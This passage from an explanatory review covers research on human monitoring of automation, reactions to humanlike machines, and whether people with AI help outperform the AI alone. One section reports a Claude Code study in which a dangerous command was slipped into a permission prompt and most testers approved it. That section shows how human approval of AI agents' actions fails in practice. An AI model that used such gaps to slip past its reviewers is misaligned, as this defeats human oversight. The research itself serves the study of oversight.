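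Other researchers have found less defensible reasons why people miss rare targets. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff argued that many misses happen because people get used to pressing the "nothing here" key, press it too soon and realise their mistake a moment later. When participants could correct their last answer, most of the extra misses on rare targets disappeared. Michael Van Wert and colleagues later found that people still missed many rare targets in more realistic baggage images, even when they could correct themselves. An undo button may therefore help with slips on easy material but do little when an error is hard to see.

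*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) summarises eye-tracking research on two ways people miss rare targets. Usually they never look directly at the target. Sometimes they look at it but mistake it for something harmless, which happens more often with rare targets than with common ones.

Dewis and colleagues then tested whether people miss rare targets because their minds drift. Sixty people each searched 1,420 displays for a T among Ls, with a T on either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, they reported whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind-wandering explained most of the low-prevalence effect.

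The researchers gave no feedback, so people couldn't blame a known mistake on mind wandering. But mind wandering can't be assigned at random, and people who were making little effort may have let their minds wander more and searched less carefully. The lowest target prevalence was 10%, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when targets appear once in a hundred or a thousand displays.

### Losing practice

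People may also miss failures because they have lost the skill to recognise them. Skill loss can't explain much in an experiment that lasts an hour or two, because participants have just learned the task, but it could matter a great deal after years of work with a dependable machine.

In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues published a study that tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for loss of flying skills. The pilots' ability to read instruments and control the aircraft by hand was a little rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots who tend to let their attention drift while the automation flies may lose more of these mental skills. The study did not follow pilots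 over the years, so it can't show how much skill each had lost.

Each mechanism needs a different remedy. Taking away a supervisor's other duties could free her attention, but errors would still be just as rare and she would not regain a skill she had lost. More practice could restore the skill, but it would not give her a reason to look at the right moment.

### How much of the job the machine does

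The degree of automation is how much of a task a machine takes over, regardless of how reliable it is. In medicine, an automated system might highlight abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or give the drug through a pump. A 2014 meta-analysis in *Human Factors* pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

The analysis used Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far two rankings agree. More automation generally went with better performance while everything worked (0.51), but with worse performance when the automation broke down completely and people had to take over (−0.34). If we ignore ties, these values mean that the higher of two degrees of automation gave better results about three times as often as worse ones in normal operation, and worse results about twice as often as better ones after a breakdown.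 More automation also went with poorer awareness of the situation (−0.29).

The trade-off was sharper in experiments that compared a machine that only gathers and analyses information with one that also chooses what to do. Across six such experiments, tau was 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. Some of the six did not test a breakdown, so the second figure comes from even fewer experiments. If the pattern holds for AI, users should be better prepared for a failure when a program summarises the evidence and leaves the choice to them than when it recommends an answer.

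The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems behave in ways that simple ones do not, and prefer to derive design principles from observations in realistic settings. Their studies of licensed operators in nuclear plant simulators did not find the trade-off. Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis used students. The trade-off was no weaker in the three that used experts, but three experiments are too few to settle the question.

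### One dangerous command among routine ones

Most of this evidence predates modern AI. Anthropic ran a much larger study with Claude Code, a tool that lets the company's Claude models write software and run commands on a computer. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user to approve commands before it runs them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study.

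Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if approved. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned these approvals.

Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts. The 5% figure is close to the 3% of permission prompts that Claude Code users refuse in ordinary work, although those are different people and most of their prompts are harmless.

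The fall over the session fits the earlier findings on single failures, but time may not be the only cause. Anthropic doesn't report whether it placed the dangerous command at random or how many testers met it late. Testers who approved prompts quickly would have reached 50 prompts sooner, so the late group may have contained more people who were careless from the start. The study also had no group with a less reliable AI, so it can't show whether a long run of harmless commands made people less careful or they would have approved almost anything anyway.

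The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Some may have recognised the danger but assumed that nothing in a test environment could be harmed. A developer whose own files were at risk might read more carefully. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual, which would make the result overstate how well human review works.

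Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It published the figures while announcing that an automated check would replace manual approval as the default on several of its plans, a decision that poor human performance supports. This doesn't make the count of 143 wrong, but other researchers would need to repeat the study with other tools and with people working on their own code.

### When a missed failure proves complacency

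Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that researchers were inferring complacency from missed failures alone. A person watching several displays can't look at all of them at once, so even if she divides her attention as well as possible, some failures will come and go while she is looking elsewhere. To show that she was complacent, a researcher has to work out how often she should have looked and show that she looked less often.

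Suppose a warning light stays on for 10 seconds, and an operator's other tasks are so important that she should check it only once every 30 seconds. If she follows that schedule, she will catch one failure in three. People in the constant groups of the 1993 experiment caught about the same share, but nobody had worked out how often they should have looked. Merritt and colleagues add that defining complacency partly by the failures it supposedly causes is circular, and they cite a review that accepts it may be rational to shift attention away from a very reliable machine.

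The 1993 comparison still provides some evidence. People whose machine varied in reliability did the same tasks and faced a similar number of failures on average as people whose machine had constant reliability, but they caught more than twice as large a share of the failures. Either the constant groups watched the machine too little, or the varying group watched it too much and neglected other tasks. To tell which, a researcher would have to set a value on each task and calculate the best way to divide attention between them.

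*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best pattern of looking in a flight simulation with one automated task and applies the result to data from an earlier experiment. In this simulation, the best pattern did not depend on the automation's reliability, although rarer errors generally justify less checking. People whose automation was highly reliable at a constant level divided their attention less efficiently than the other participants, so they fell short of the best pattern.

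But they used their attention more efficiently over time, and growing complacency should have made them less efficient. The paper therefore concludes that complacency doesn't explain their poor monitoring. Bailey found that detection declined with experience, but both results can be true. Someone who learns to look at a dependable display less often may miss more of its rare failures and still make better use of her attention overall.

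Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey answered part of the objection in 2008 by recording what people checked. In a simulated process-control system, 24 participants received automated diagnoses of faults and could look up the information needed to confirm each one. They looked up less than full confirmation required, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to check especially little. It is less clear whether participants checked too little, because confirming every diagnosis in full may take more time than it is worth.

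The experiments with a single failure do not answer the objection. Foroughi and colleagues recorded where people looked, which helps explain why they missed the failure, but did not calculate where they should have looked. Körber and colleagues have a stronger case because both groups faced the same road and the same obstacle, and a collision is a serious consequence of attending to something else. But the collisions were simulated, so the drivers may have taken them less seriously than real ones.

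Anthropic's testers had to respond to the prompt, so looking at another display cannot explain why they missed the dangerous command. Most of those who approved it could probably have caught it, because it was clearly dangerous and would have taken seconds to read. Approving it was therefore overreliance in the narrow sense. This doesn't show that the testers misjudged their own interests, since a dangerous command could not hurt them and careful reading would have slowed them down.

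## Experiments on eeriness, threat and forgivable mistakes

Many people in the monitoring experiments left a reliable machine unwatched. Research on humanlike robots raises the opposite possibility, that people could recoil from a very capable machine even while accepting that it is accurate. Psychologists have tested parts of this idea by varying how human a machine looks, whether it seems to have feelings, and whether people are told it can outperform them.

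### What Mori's curve plots

The uncanny valley began as advice to designers. Mori (2012), in *The Uncanny Valley*, the authorised English version of an essay he published in 1970 as a robotics professor in Tokyo, described how people's affinity for a machine changes as it becomes more like a person. People feel hardly any affinity for an industrial robot arm, which looks nothing like a person, and much more for a toy robot with a face and limbs. After this first peak, affinity falls sharply into the valley. A realistic prosthetic hand, for example, can pass for a real one until someone shakes it and feels its cold, limp grip, and then it becomes eerie. Affinity recovers only as the likeness becomes complete, and reaches a second peak with a healthy human being. Mori thought that movement would deepen the valley, and he advised designers to stop at the first peak.

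Neither axis of Mori's curve measures accuracy. The horizontal axis ends at a healthy person, so the curve doesn't cover machines that are better than people. Mori does mention in a footnote that some people see the true appeal of robots in their potential to exceed humans.

Applying the curve to a flawless advisor therefore requires the extra assumption that an advisor without mistakes seems almost human. One could as easily assume that it would seem plainly mechanical, since everybody makes mistakes. It would then be near the industrial arm on the curve, where people feel little affinity and no unease.

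### How well the valley holds up

Mori gave examples but no data. In *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables*, Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2022) pooled 247 results from 72 studies and found a large average effect, with a Hedges' g of 1.01 (g is Cohen's d corrected for small samples). Small studies tended to report larger effects, which often means that small studies with weak results went unpublished. When Diel and colleagues removed roughly the least precise quarter of the results, g fell to 0.68, which is still substantial.

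The average combines two different comparisons. People respond better to real humans than to near-humans (g = 1.34), which is the far side of the valley. They also respond better to moderately humanlike figures than to near-humans (g = 0.64), which is the near side. The near-side effect distinguishes Mori's claim from a simple preference for things that look more human, which would also produce the far-side effect.

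A second meta-analysis did not find the drop. Mara, Appel and Gnambs (2022), in *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, combined 49 studies in which 3,556 people rated real robots, in person or in pictures, on the same two questionnaires. Liking rose with human likeness and levelled off about three-quarters of the way up the likeness scale. But hardly any of the robots scored higher than that, and a third of the ratings were of a single model, the small, toy-like NAO. Mara and colleagues concluded that their data could neither confirm nor reject the uncanny valley.

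The two reviews disagree partly because they cover different objects. Many of the studies behind the larger effect used computer-distorted faces or blends of two photographs. The distorted faces, which researchers had made to look wrong, gave the largest effect of any technique (g = 1.46). The robots that people have rated are mostly too cartoonish to reach the uncanny valley. An online experiment described in Robophilosophy's *The Uncanny Social Robot* produced yet another pattern, in which liking and trustworthiness fell steadily and uncanniness rose steadily as robots became more human.

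Diel and colleagues sorted researchers' methods for creating stimuli into ten types, including swapping facial features, altering movement and using synthetic voices. None of the ten types involves changing how often the figure is right.

### Why near-humans might unsettle people

Many researchers attribute the effect to mismatched features. For example, lifelike skin leads people to expect a human face, and glassy eyes violate that expectation. Diel and colleagues found that altered or artificial animals also disturb people, which fits this account but is hard to explain with a theory about humans alone. A text advisor has no face, but perfect answers in a warm, hesitant tone might also count as a mismatch. If so, a plainer tone should remove the unease without reducing accuracy.

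Another explanation concerns the mind people perceive behind the face. Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner proposed that people accept machines with agency, the capacity to plan and act, but are disturbed by machines that seem to have experience, the capacity to feel.

The remaining explanation is that people like to think some abilities set humans apart, and feel threatened when a machine shares them. Stein and MacDorman (2024) apply this idea to systems such as ChatGPT in *After confronting one uncanny valley, another awaits*, a commentary that reports no new experiment. They describe an "uncanny valley of mind", an aversion to machines that think, behave or feel too much like people, and list higher-order cognition, empathy and creativity among the abilities at stake. Ratajczyk, in a doctoral dissertation on the uncanny valley, found that people's beliefs about human uniqueness affected how eerie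 they found humanlike characters.

Only the last explanation gives superior ability a clear role. A machine that looks odd or seems to have feelings could be equally eerie whether it is right or wrong, but one that beats people at something they are proud of might threaten them because it is so good.

### A powerful computer and a feeling one

In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) separated the effect of a machine's mind from that of its appearance by describing the machine in words. Forty-five people read about a supercomputer called the Delta-Cray. One group read that it was "like a normal computer, but much more powerful", another that it could plan ahead and act independently with self-control, and a third that it could feel hunger, fear and other emotions. Everyone then rated how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out they felt, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

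The feeling computer scored an average of 3.27 for unease, the planning one 1.36 and the merely powerful one 1.22. The last two scores did not differ significantly. Gray and Wegner used the powerful computer as their baseline, so they had no ordinary computer to compare it with. But the scale starts at 1, so the extra power can't have added more than 0.22 points to the average. Although each group had only about 15 people, the gap between the feeling computer and the others was far too large to be due to chance.

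The other experiments support the same account. A robot called Kaspar was more unnerving when people could see its humanlike face than when they saw only the wiring at its back (1.77 against 1.32), and people who thought it had more capacity to feel were more unnerved. A man described as unable to feel pain, pleasure or fear was rated more unnerving (2.88) than one described as unable to plan (1.98) or as normal (1.88). People seem to expect humans to have feelings and machines to lack them, and to be disturbed when either expectation fails.

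The ability to plan may also make a machine somewhat eerie, though. *The Uncanny of Mind in a Machine*, by Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues, reports four online experiments with written descriptions of a new generation of robots. Again, robots that could feel seemed eeriest, but robots that could plan and control themselves were eerier than robots that were simply tools. This result may differ from Gray and Wegner's because a robot that makes its own plans can also move about and act on them. Participants in neither study were told how good the plans were.

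Stein and Ohler (2017), in *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind*, came closer to testing a conversational AI. In virtual reality, 92 people watched the same empathic conversation between two humanlike characters, but received different explanations of it beforehand. According to Digital Trends, the four groups were told that either humans or a computer controlled the characters, and that the dialogue was either scripted or created by an AI. The people who believed that a computer controlled the characters and an AI had created the dialogue found the scene eerier than the others did.

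Since everyone saw the same scene, odd faces or clumsy movements can't explain the difference. Viewers were responding to the idea of a machine that understands feelings. The experiment was small, with about 23 people per group, and took place years before millions of people began having such conversations with chatbots every day. Its results also may not apply much to advice, because the viewers only watched the characters and didn't ask them questions that had right answers.

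### Robots that outperform people

In *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat* (2016), Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues showed 311 Americans a four-minute documentary-style video about robots. It included an interview with either a small robot called NAO or Geminoid HI-2, an android with skin, hair and clothes that is a replica of its engineer. Half of each group heard that the new generation of robots could outperform humans at weightlifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving, while the other half heard only that the robots could do these things.

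Viewers then rated how much robots in general threatened human jobs, resources and safety, and how much they threatened human identity and uniqueness. They also rated their support for publicly funded robotics research. The table shows the average ratings.

| Robot in the interview | What viewers heard about robots | Threat to jobs and safety (1–7) | Threat to identity (1–7) | Support for research (1–10) |
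|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android | they outperform people | 4.88 | 4.56 | 5.12 |
| Android | they can do the tasks | 4.33 | 3.87 | 5.94 |
| NAO | they outperform people | 4.25 | 3.65 | 5.85 |
| NAO | they can do the tasks | 4.49 | 3.74 | 5.21 |

Superior ability made robots seem more threatening only when viewers had seen the android. The increase was moderate, with a Cohen's d of about 0.41 for threat to jobs and safety and 0.43 for threat to human identity. A random viewer who heard that androids outperform people would see a greater threat to identity than a random viewer from the other android group about 62% of the time. With the NAO, the same claim made no significant difference. Contrary to what Yogeeswaran and colleagues had expected, superior ability did not matter by itself.

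This is the best evidence here that being outperformed can disturb people, and it also suggests that an advisor without a human body may not have this effect. But the study used only two robots, which may have differed in friendliness or repulsiveness as well as human likeness. In a pilot study, people rated the android just one point more humanlike than the NAO on a seven-point scale. Groups of about 75 can also miss modest effects, so the claim of superiority might still have raised identity threat from the NAO by as much as 0.4 points. The experiment did not include a machine with no human features.

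Threat is also different from eeriness, although the two are related. Diel and colleagues cite an analysis in which ratings of robots as uncanny and eerie clustered with ratings of them as threatening. Yogeeswaran's questions, however, were about society, and a person can believe that robots will take people's jobs yet feel comfortable asking one for directions. The viewers never had to accept or reject a robot's advice, and their reduced support for research is a political opinion that could come from a sensible worry about employment.

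People may also cope with a capable machine by changing what they think makes humans special. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin reported in 2023 that after reading about advances in AI, people rated distinctively human attributes, such as having a personality or moral beliefs, as more essential to being human. Someone who responds this way can admit that a program is better at diagnosis and keep using it. How threatened people feel may depend more on whether humans can control a machine than on how capable it is. In 2017 Jakub Złotowski, Kumar Yogeeswaran and Christoph Bartneck found that people felt more threatened by robots that could supposedly disregard human commands than by robots that could not.

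*Now you feel it, now you don't* (2016) studied the eeriness people feel when observing robots and other people, and found that the best predictor of eeriness towards robots was a lack of perceived usefulness. This is a correlation, and people may call a robot useless because it makes them uneasy. But if usefulness does reduce unease, an advisor that is always right should be among the least eerie machines.

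### Mistakes that make an advisor likeable

If perfection puts people off, a small mistake might win them back. Elliot Aronson, Ben Willerman and Joanne Floyd described a version of this idea, the pratfall effect, in 1966. Male students listened to a recording of a man trying out for a college quiz team. He answered 92% of the difficult questions correctly in some versions and 30% in others. Some listeners also heard him spill coffee over himself at the end.

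Spilling coffee made the excellent contestant more attractive and the mediocre one less so. Aronson and colleagues suggested that a blunder makes a superior person seem more human and approachable. An advisor with an outstanding record resembles the excellent contestant, so the effect suggests that people would like it more if it were a little clumsy. But listeners who heard no spill did not dislike the excellent contestant; they only liked him less than listeners who heard one.

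Spilling coffee also has no bearing on quiz questions, so it gave nobody a reason to doubt the contestant's answers, which were still right 92% of the time. In the algorithm-aversion experiments, by contrast, people lost confidence after seeing errors in the forecasts themselves.

Nicole Mirnig and colleagues found something similar with a robot in *To Err Is Robot* (2017). A NAO robot interviewed 45 people and then guided them through building tasks with Lego bricks. The researchers programmed it to behave flawlessly with some participants and to break social norms or suffer technical failures with others. People liked the faulty robot significantly more, and rated it as no less intelligent and no more or less humanlike. If the pratfall effect worked by making the robot seem more human, people would probably have rated the faulty robot as more humanlike. The faults may just have made a stiff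 encounter more entertaining.

How much people like a robot is a poor guide to how well they work with it. In a 2013 experiment, Maha Salem and colleagues had a humanoid robot tell people where to put kitchen items. When some of its gestures contradicted its words, people found it more likeable and more humanlike, but they did the task worse. Less useful help could likewise make an advisor more popular.

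People can also obey a robot they trust less. In a later study by Salem and colleagues (2015), 40 people visited a house where a robot either worked properly or made obvious mistakes. They rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy. The robot then made some odd requests, such as asking them to pour orange juice into a plant pot, and the mistakes had no substantial effect on whether people complied. They may have assumed that the researchers wanted them to comply, which would have hidden any effect of distrust.

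At most, these results support designing an advisor with harmless imperfections. A joke that falls flat or a clumsy greeting might make an excellent system more likeable without affecting its recommendations. None of these experiments suggests that patients or doctors would like an advisor more for giving a wrong dose or diagnosis.

### An experiment that would test uncanny rejection

None of these experiments made an advisor perfectly accurate and then measured whether people found it eerie or refused its advice. The claim that people reject flawless advice as uncanny is therefore an extrapolation, from faces to answers and from feelings about robots to decisions about advice. The closest results give it little support. A far more powerful computer barely unsettled anyone, and a claim of superhuman ability raised the sense of threat only when the machine also had a humanlike body.

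In a direct test, people would get advice on 50 questions and learn the right answer to each from a source they trust before moving on to the next. The advisor would make no mistakes, one mistake or five, depending on the group. Researchers would need to fix these numbers in advance, because if the advisor instead had a 2% chance of error on each question, about 36% of participants would see no errors and have the same experience as the group with the perfect advisor.

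Participants would then rate the advisor's accuracy, its eeriness and how much they liked it, and choose an advisor for 50 more questions at 10 cents per correct answer. They could keep the one they had or switch to another that had made five mistakes in 50. Participants who left the perfect advisor could expect to earn about 50 cents less if they followed the advice they were given and both advisors kept up their records. The result would count as uncanny rejection if people left the perfect advisor more often than the one with a single mistake, even though they rated the perfect advisor as more accurate and knew how much money they would give up by leaving.

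Suspicion could produce the same choices, since people might think the perfect record was faked. Letting participants check a sample of the answers could reduce that worry. Other groups could receive the same perfect advice from a human expert. If people abandoned the flawless human as often as the flawless machine, they would probably be reacting to the perfect record rather than to the machine. The machine should also appear in more than one form, for example as plain text and as a speaking humanlike face, because Yogeeswaran's results suggest the effect may depend on a human appearance. The experiment would need about 85 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference in eeriness as large as the difference in identity threat between the android groups. Detecting a difference half that size would require several times as many people.

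The eeriness would also have to last beyond the first session. Yogeeswaran and colleagues mention earlier work in which people got used to an android's unfamiliar appearance after a few interactions. Eeriness that fades within a week would matter to a company launching a product, but much less to a hospital whose staff consult the same system every day for years.

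## Comparisons of people alone, machines alone and the two together

A person can be comfortable with a very good machine and consult it on every case, yet reject so much of its correct advice that her decisions are worse than the machine's own. Researchers can measure this loss by comparing how well people do alone, the machine does alone, and people do with its help. These comparisons provide the best evidence that underreliance is a bigger problem than overreliance with very good machines.

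### Why the machine needs its own score

Many studies compare people who have an AI's help with people who don't, but not with the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with an AI's advice, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. The advice seems to have helped people a great deal, but they were still 4 percentage points less accurate than the AI by itself.

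People in the same experiment also classified pictures of birds. They were right 81% of the time alone, and the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People who had the AI's advice were right 90% of the time, so each partner added something the other lacked.

Vaccaro and colleagues use "human augmentation" to mean that people and AI together do better than people alone, and "human-AI synergy" to mean that the two together do better than either alone. Augmentation is the right measure if the law requires a person to decide and a hospital only wants to know whether AI advice improves those decisions. If the hospital could let the AI decide, it also needs to know how well the AI does alone.

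### What the pooled experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

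In over 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to rely on the AI. The figures for birds and hotel reviews fit this idea. Assuming people and the AI made their errors independently, when only one of them was right, people chose the right answer about 86% of the time for birds but only 60% of the time for hotel reviews. Always following the AI in those hotel review cases would have given the right answer 69% of the time.

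Later evidence supports the 2024 review's finding. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the original. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). It had seemed possible that the problem was fading, because the 2024 review found no overall loss or gain in just its studies from 2022 and 2023, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes.

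Only 54 of the newer experiments tested the AI alone. The loss shrinks to −0.20 when the outliers are excluded. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of their work. Both reviews also decide whether the person or the AI is better after seeing the scores, which slightly favours whichever scored higher by chance. This could exaggerate the loss when the two are nearly equal, but it matters little when the AI is much better.

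### How much people take away from a very good machine

Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey argued in 2025 that highly reliable decision aids often lead to disappointing results because of how people use them. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* presents the argument for general readers. It uses the German word *verschlimmbessern*, "to make something worse by trying to improve it", and gives examples from medicine, baggage screening, face matching, sports betting and fake reviews.

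Some of the clearest figures come from face matching, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person, as a passport officer does. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, analysed data from 101 people who judged 84 pairs of faces with help from a simulated recognition system. The system was right on 82 pairs, or 97.6%. People averaged 75.8% correct without help and 85.0% with it.

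With an accuracy of 85.0%, the average participant got between 12 and 13 pairs wrong. The system made only two mistakes, so she must have overridden at least ten of its correct answers. Even if she corrected both mistakes, only about one in seven of her overrides was right.

In Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, 129 people first answered by themselves, then saw the system's answer and gave a final one. The researchers told them truthfully that the system would be right on 92.3% of pairs, but their final answers were less accurate than that on average. Giving their own answer first may have made people more reluctant to change it. Hua and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people scored below 100% even with a system that made no errors.

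In-Mind cites a study in which experienced radiologists diagnosed a type of lung cancer from scans with about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for an AI. Radiologists working with the AI did worse than the AI alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with a similar result. Physicians scored 74% with ordinary resources and 76% when they also had a language model, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

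Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave 45 novices a baggage-screening aid that was right 85% of the time. The aid made their overall performance worse, which the researchers attribute to its being only moderately reliable. People who reject advice from an aid that is no better than they are may be behaving sensibly.

### When an override helps

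Suppose a machine answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer corrects 30 of the errors but also overturns 95 of the 950 right answers. The number of right answers is now

950 + 30 − 95 = 885

so accuracy has fallen from 95% to 88.5%. The reviewer has some skill, because she overturned 60% of the wrong answers and only 10% of the right ones. But there were 19 times as many right answers for her to spoil.

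Let N be the number of overrides and q the share of them in which the machine was wrong. Each override of a wrong answer adds one right answer, and each override of a right answer removes one, so the total changes by

N × q − N × (1 − q) = N × (2q − 1)

This is positive only if q is greater than one half, so an override helps on average only if the machine is wrong in more than half of the cases that the reviewer overrides. In the example, the machine was wrong in 30 of 125, or 24%. If there are more than two possible answers, a q above one half isn't enough, because the reviewer may replace one wrong answer with another.

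The rule gets harder to satisfy as the machine improves. If the machine's error rate is p, the reviewer must be more than (1 − p)/p times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. That threshold is 19 at an error rate of 5% and 99 at 1%. A reviewer whose judgement stays the same while the machine improves will eventually start to do harm. The rule is also a reason for a physician not to overrule Microsoft's diagnostic system at every disagreement.

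People can be more accurate than the machine. In *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system*, inspectors and a program that detects contraband judged 33,819 images. They disagreed on 6,397, and an expert who reviewed the decisions sided with the inspectors in 75% of those.

When inspectors disagreed with the program, they were right 84% of the time if they cleared an image after it raised an alarm, but only 31% of the time if they rejected an image it had cleared. Inspectors would therefore be most accurate on average if they overruled this program's alarms when they disagreed but accepted its all-clears.

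### Why people overrule better machines

In-Mind suggests three causes: people responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, they underestimate how good the machine is, and they trust human judgement more (the "imperfect automation schema" again). The experiments above did not test whether people overrule machines to feel useful, but there is some evidence that people underestimate machines.

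In the data that Carragher and colleagues analysed, people who said they would rather work with the system again than with a human gained 12.9 percentage points from its help, while those who preferred a human gained 5.6. They stated this preference after the task, so a good experience with the system may have caused it. A second experiment, with 160 people and a system that was right 95% of the time, also measured trust beforehand. People who trusted the system more relative to themselves gained more from it, but on average even those who trusted it did worse than the system alone.

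Feedback can improve how well people perform with a machine's help. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* measured how well people distinguish critical cases from normal ones, using a score called d′ that is 0 for guessing and rises with skill. People scored about 1.8 alone, 2.0 with help from a system that was better at this than they were, and 2.48 when they had both the system and feedback.

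People may also hold back from following a machine because they know it makes some errors. Starke and Baber, in *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, gave 36 people an aid for detecting financial fraud. People followed it systematically only if they knew it was 100% reliable, not 90% or 80%. This is weak evidence, since each group had roughly nine people. If the finding holds, people could lose much of the benefit of a machine that is right 98% of the time by trying to catch its few errors.

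Another cause is that people misjudge how much the machine's evidence overlaps with their own. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading. If a radiologist and an AI both base their readings on the same shadow on a scan, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent readings.

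*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) works out what happens when people ignore the overlap between their own information and the AI's. A person who allows for the overlap perfectly always adds something, however good the AI is, because she can pick out the part of her information that the AI lacks. If she ignores the overlap, the AI alone does better than the two together once its ability passes a certain level. The case for leaving people out therefore depends on how they combine evidence, and could weaken if they learned to do it better.

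### Keeping the two judgements separate

An organisation can also avoid asking people to weigh the machine's advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied one such procedure, the hybrid confirmation tree, in *Beyond AI advice*. A person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

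The researchers compared this tree with ordinary AI advice in ten datasets, including ones on skin cancer, colonoscopy, faked videos and predictions of rearrest. They simulated the tree by pairing people who had judged the same cases without AI, rather than running it live. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

The gain came from how disagreements were resolved. The AI was right 77% of the time. It disagreed with the person and was right in 21% of all cases, and it disagreed and was wrong in 13%. The table shows how often each procedure reached the right answer when the two disagreed.

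| Disagreement | Person who sees the AI's advice | Second person who breaks the tie |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, first person right | 80% | 47% |

We estimate from these averages that people who saw the advice wrongly overruled the AI in about 14% of all cases (66% of 21%) and rightly in about 10% (80% of 13%), so fewer than half of their overrides helped. The tree wrongly overruled the AI in about 6% of cases and rightly in about as many. On this rough estimate, the tree stopped people from making the AI's results worse but did not improve on what the AI achieved alone. The balance varied between datasets, and where people with advice already outperformed the AI, the tree increased their lead.

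The tree overrules an AI only when two people independently reach the opposite answer. If everyone's errors are independent and each person is right 90% of the time, two people who agree are 81 times as likely to be right as wrong. That justifies overruling an AI that is right 98% of the time, for which the odds are 49 to 1. If each person is right only 80% of the time, the odds are 16 to 1, too low to justify overruling an AI that is right 95% of the time (19 to 1). In practice, people often make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence. The tree also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

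Combining separate human and AI judgements improves accuracy little if the AI is much more accurate than people and nobody knows when it is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected answers from over 420 laypeople and the language model GPT-5-mini to questions that tested knowledge, reading and the detection of deception. The model got 68.9% right, compared with 49.9% for the majority answer among people. Choosing between the two answers by stated confidence raised accuracy to 69.3%, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

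People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. A perfect method of choosing between their answers could therefore have reached about 78% accuracy, but the model's confidence was a poor predictor of when only the people were right. Experts might have done better than laypeople, particularly on the advanced science questions.

Results from medicine are more encouraging. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 2,100 written cases in which mixed groups of people and AI systems outperformed people alone and AI systems alone, because people and AI made different errors. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and an AI each made a diagnosis, and the AI then wrote a comparison of the two. Clinicians scored 82% to 85% this way, compared with 75% using ordinary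 resources. The AI alone scored 90%, but its lead over the clinicians who worked with it could be due to chance.

### What average accuracy leaves out

The case for deferring to the machine assumes that all errors are equally bad. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that people may be worth including if they prevent rare but very harmful errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average. The reviewer who corrected 30 errors and introduced 95 did more good than harm if each error she corrected was more than 3.2 times as bad as each one she introduced. In the security images, inspectors who rejected what the program had cleared found 339 items of contraband and made 745 needless rejections. Overruling the program was worthwhile if missing an item is more than about 2.2 times as bad as a needless rejection.

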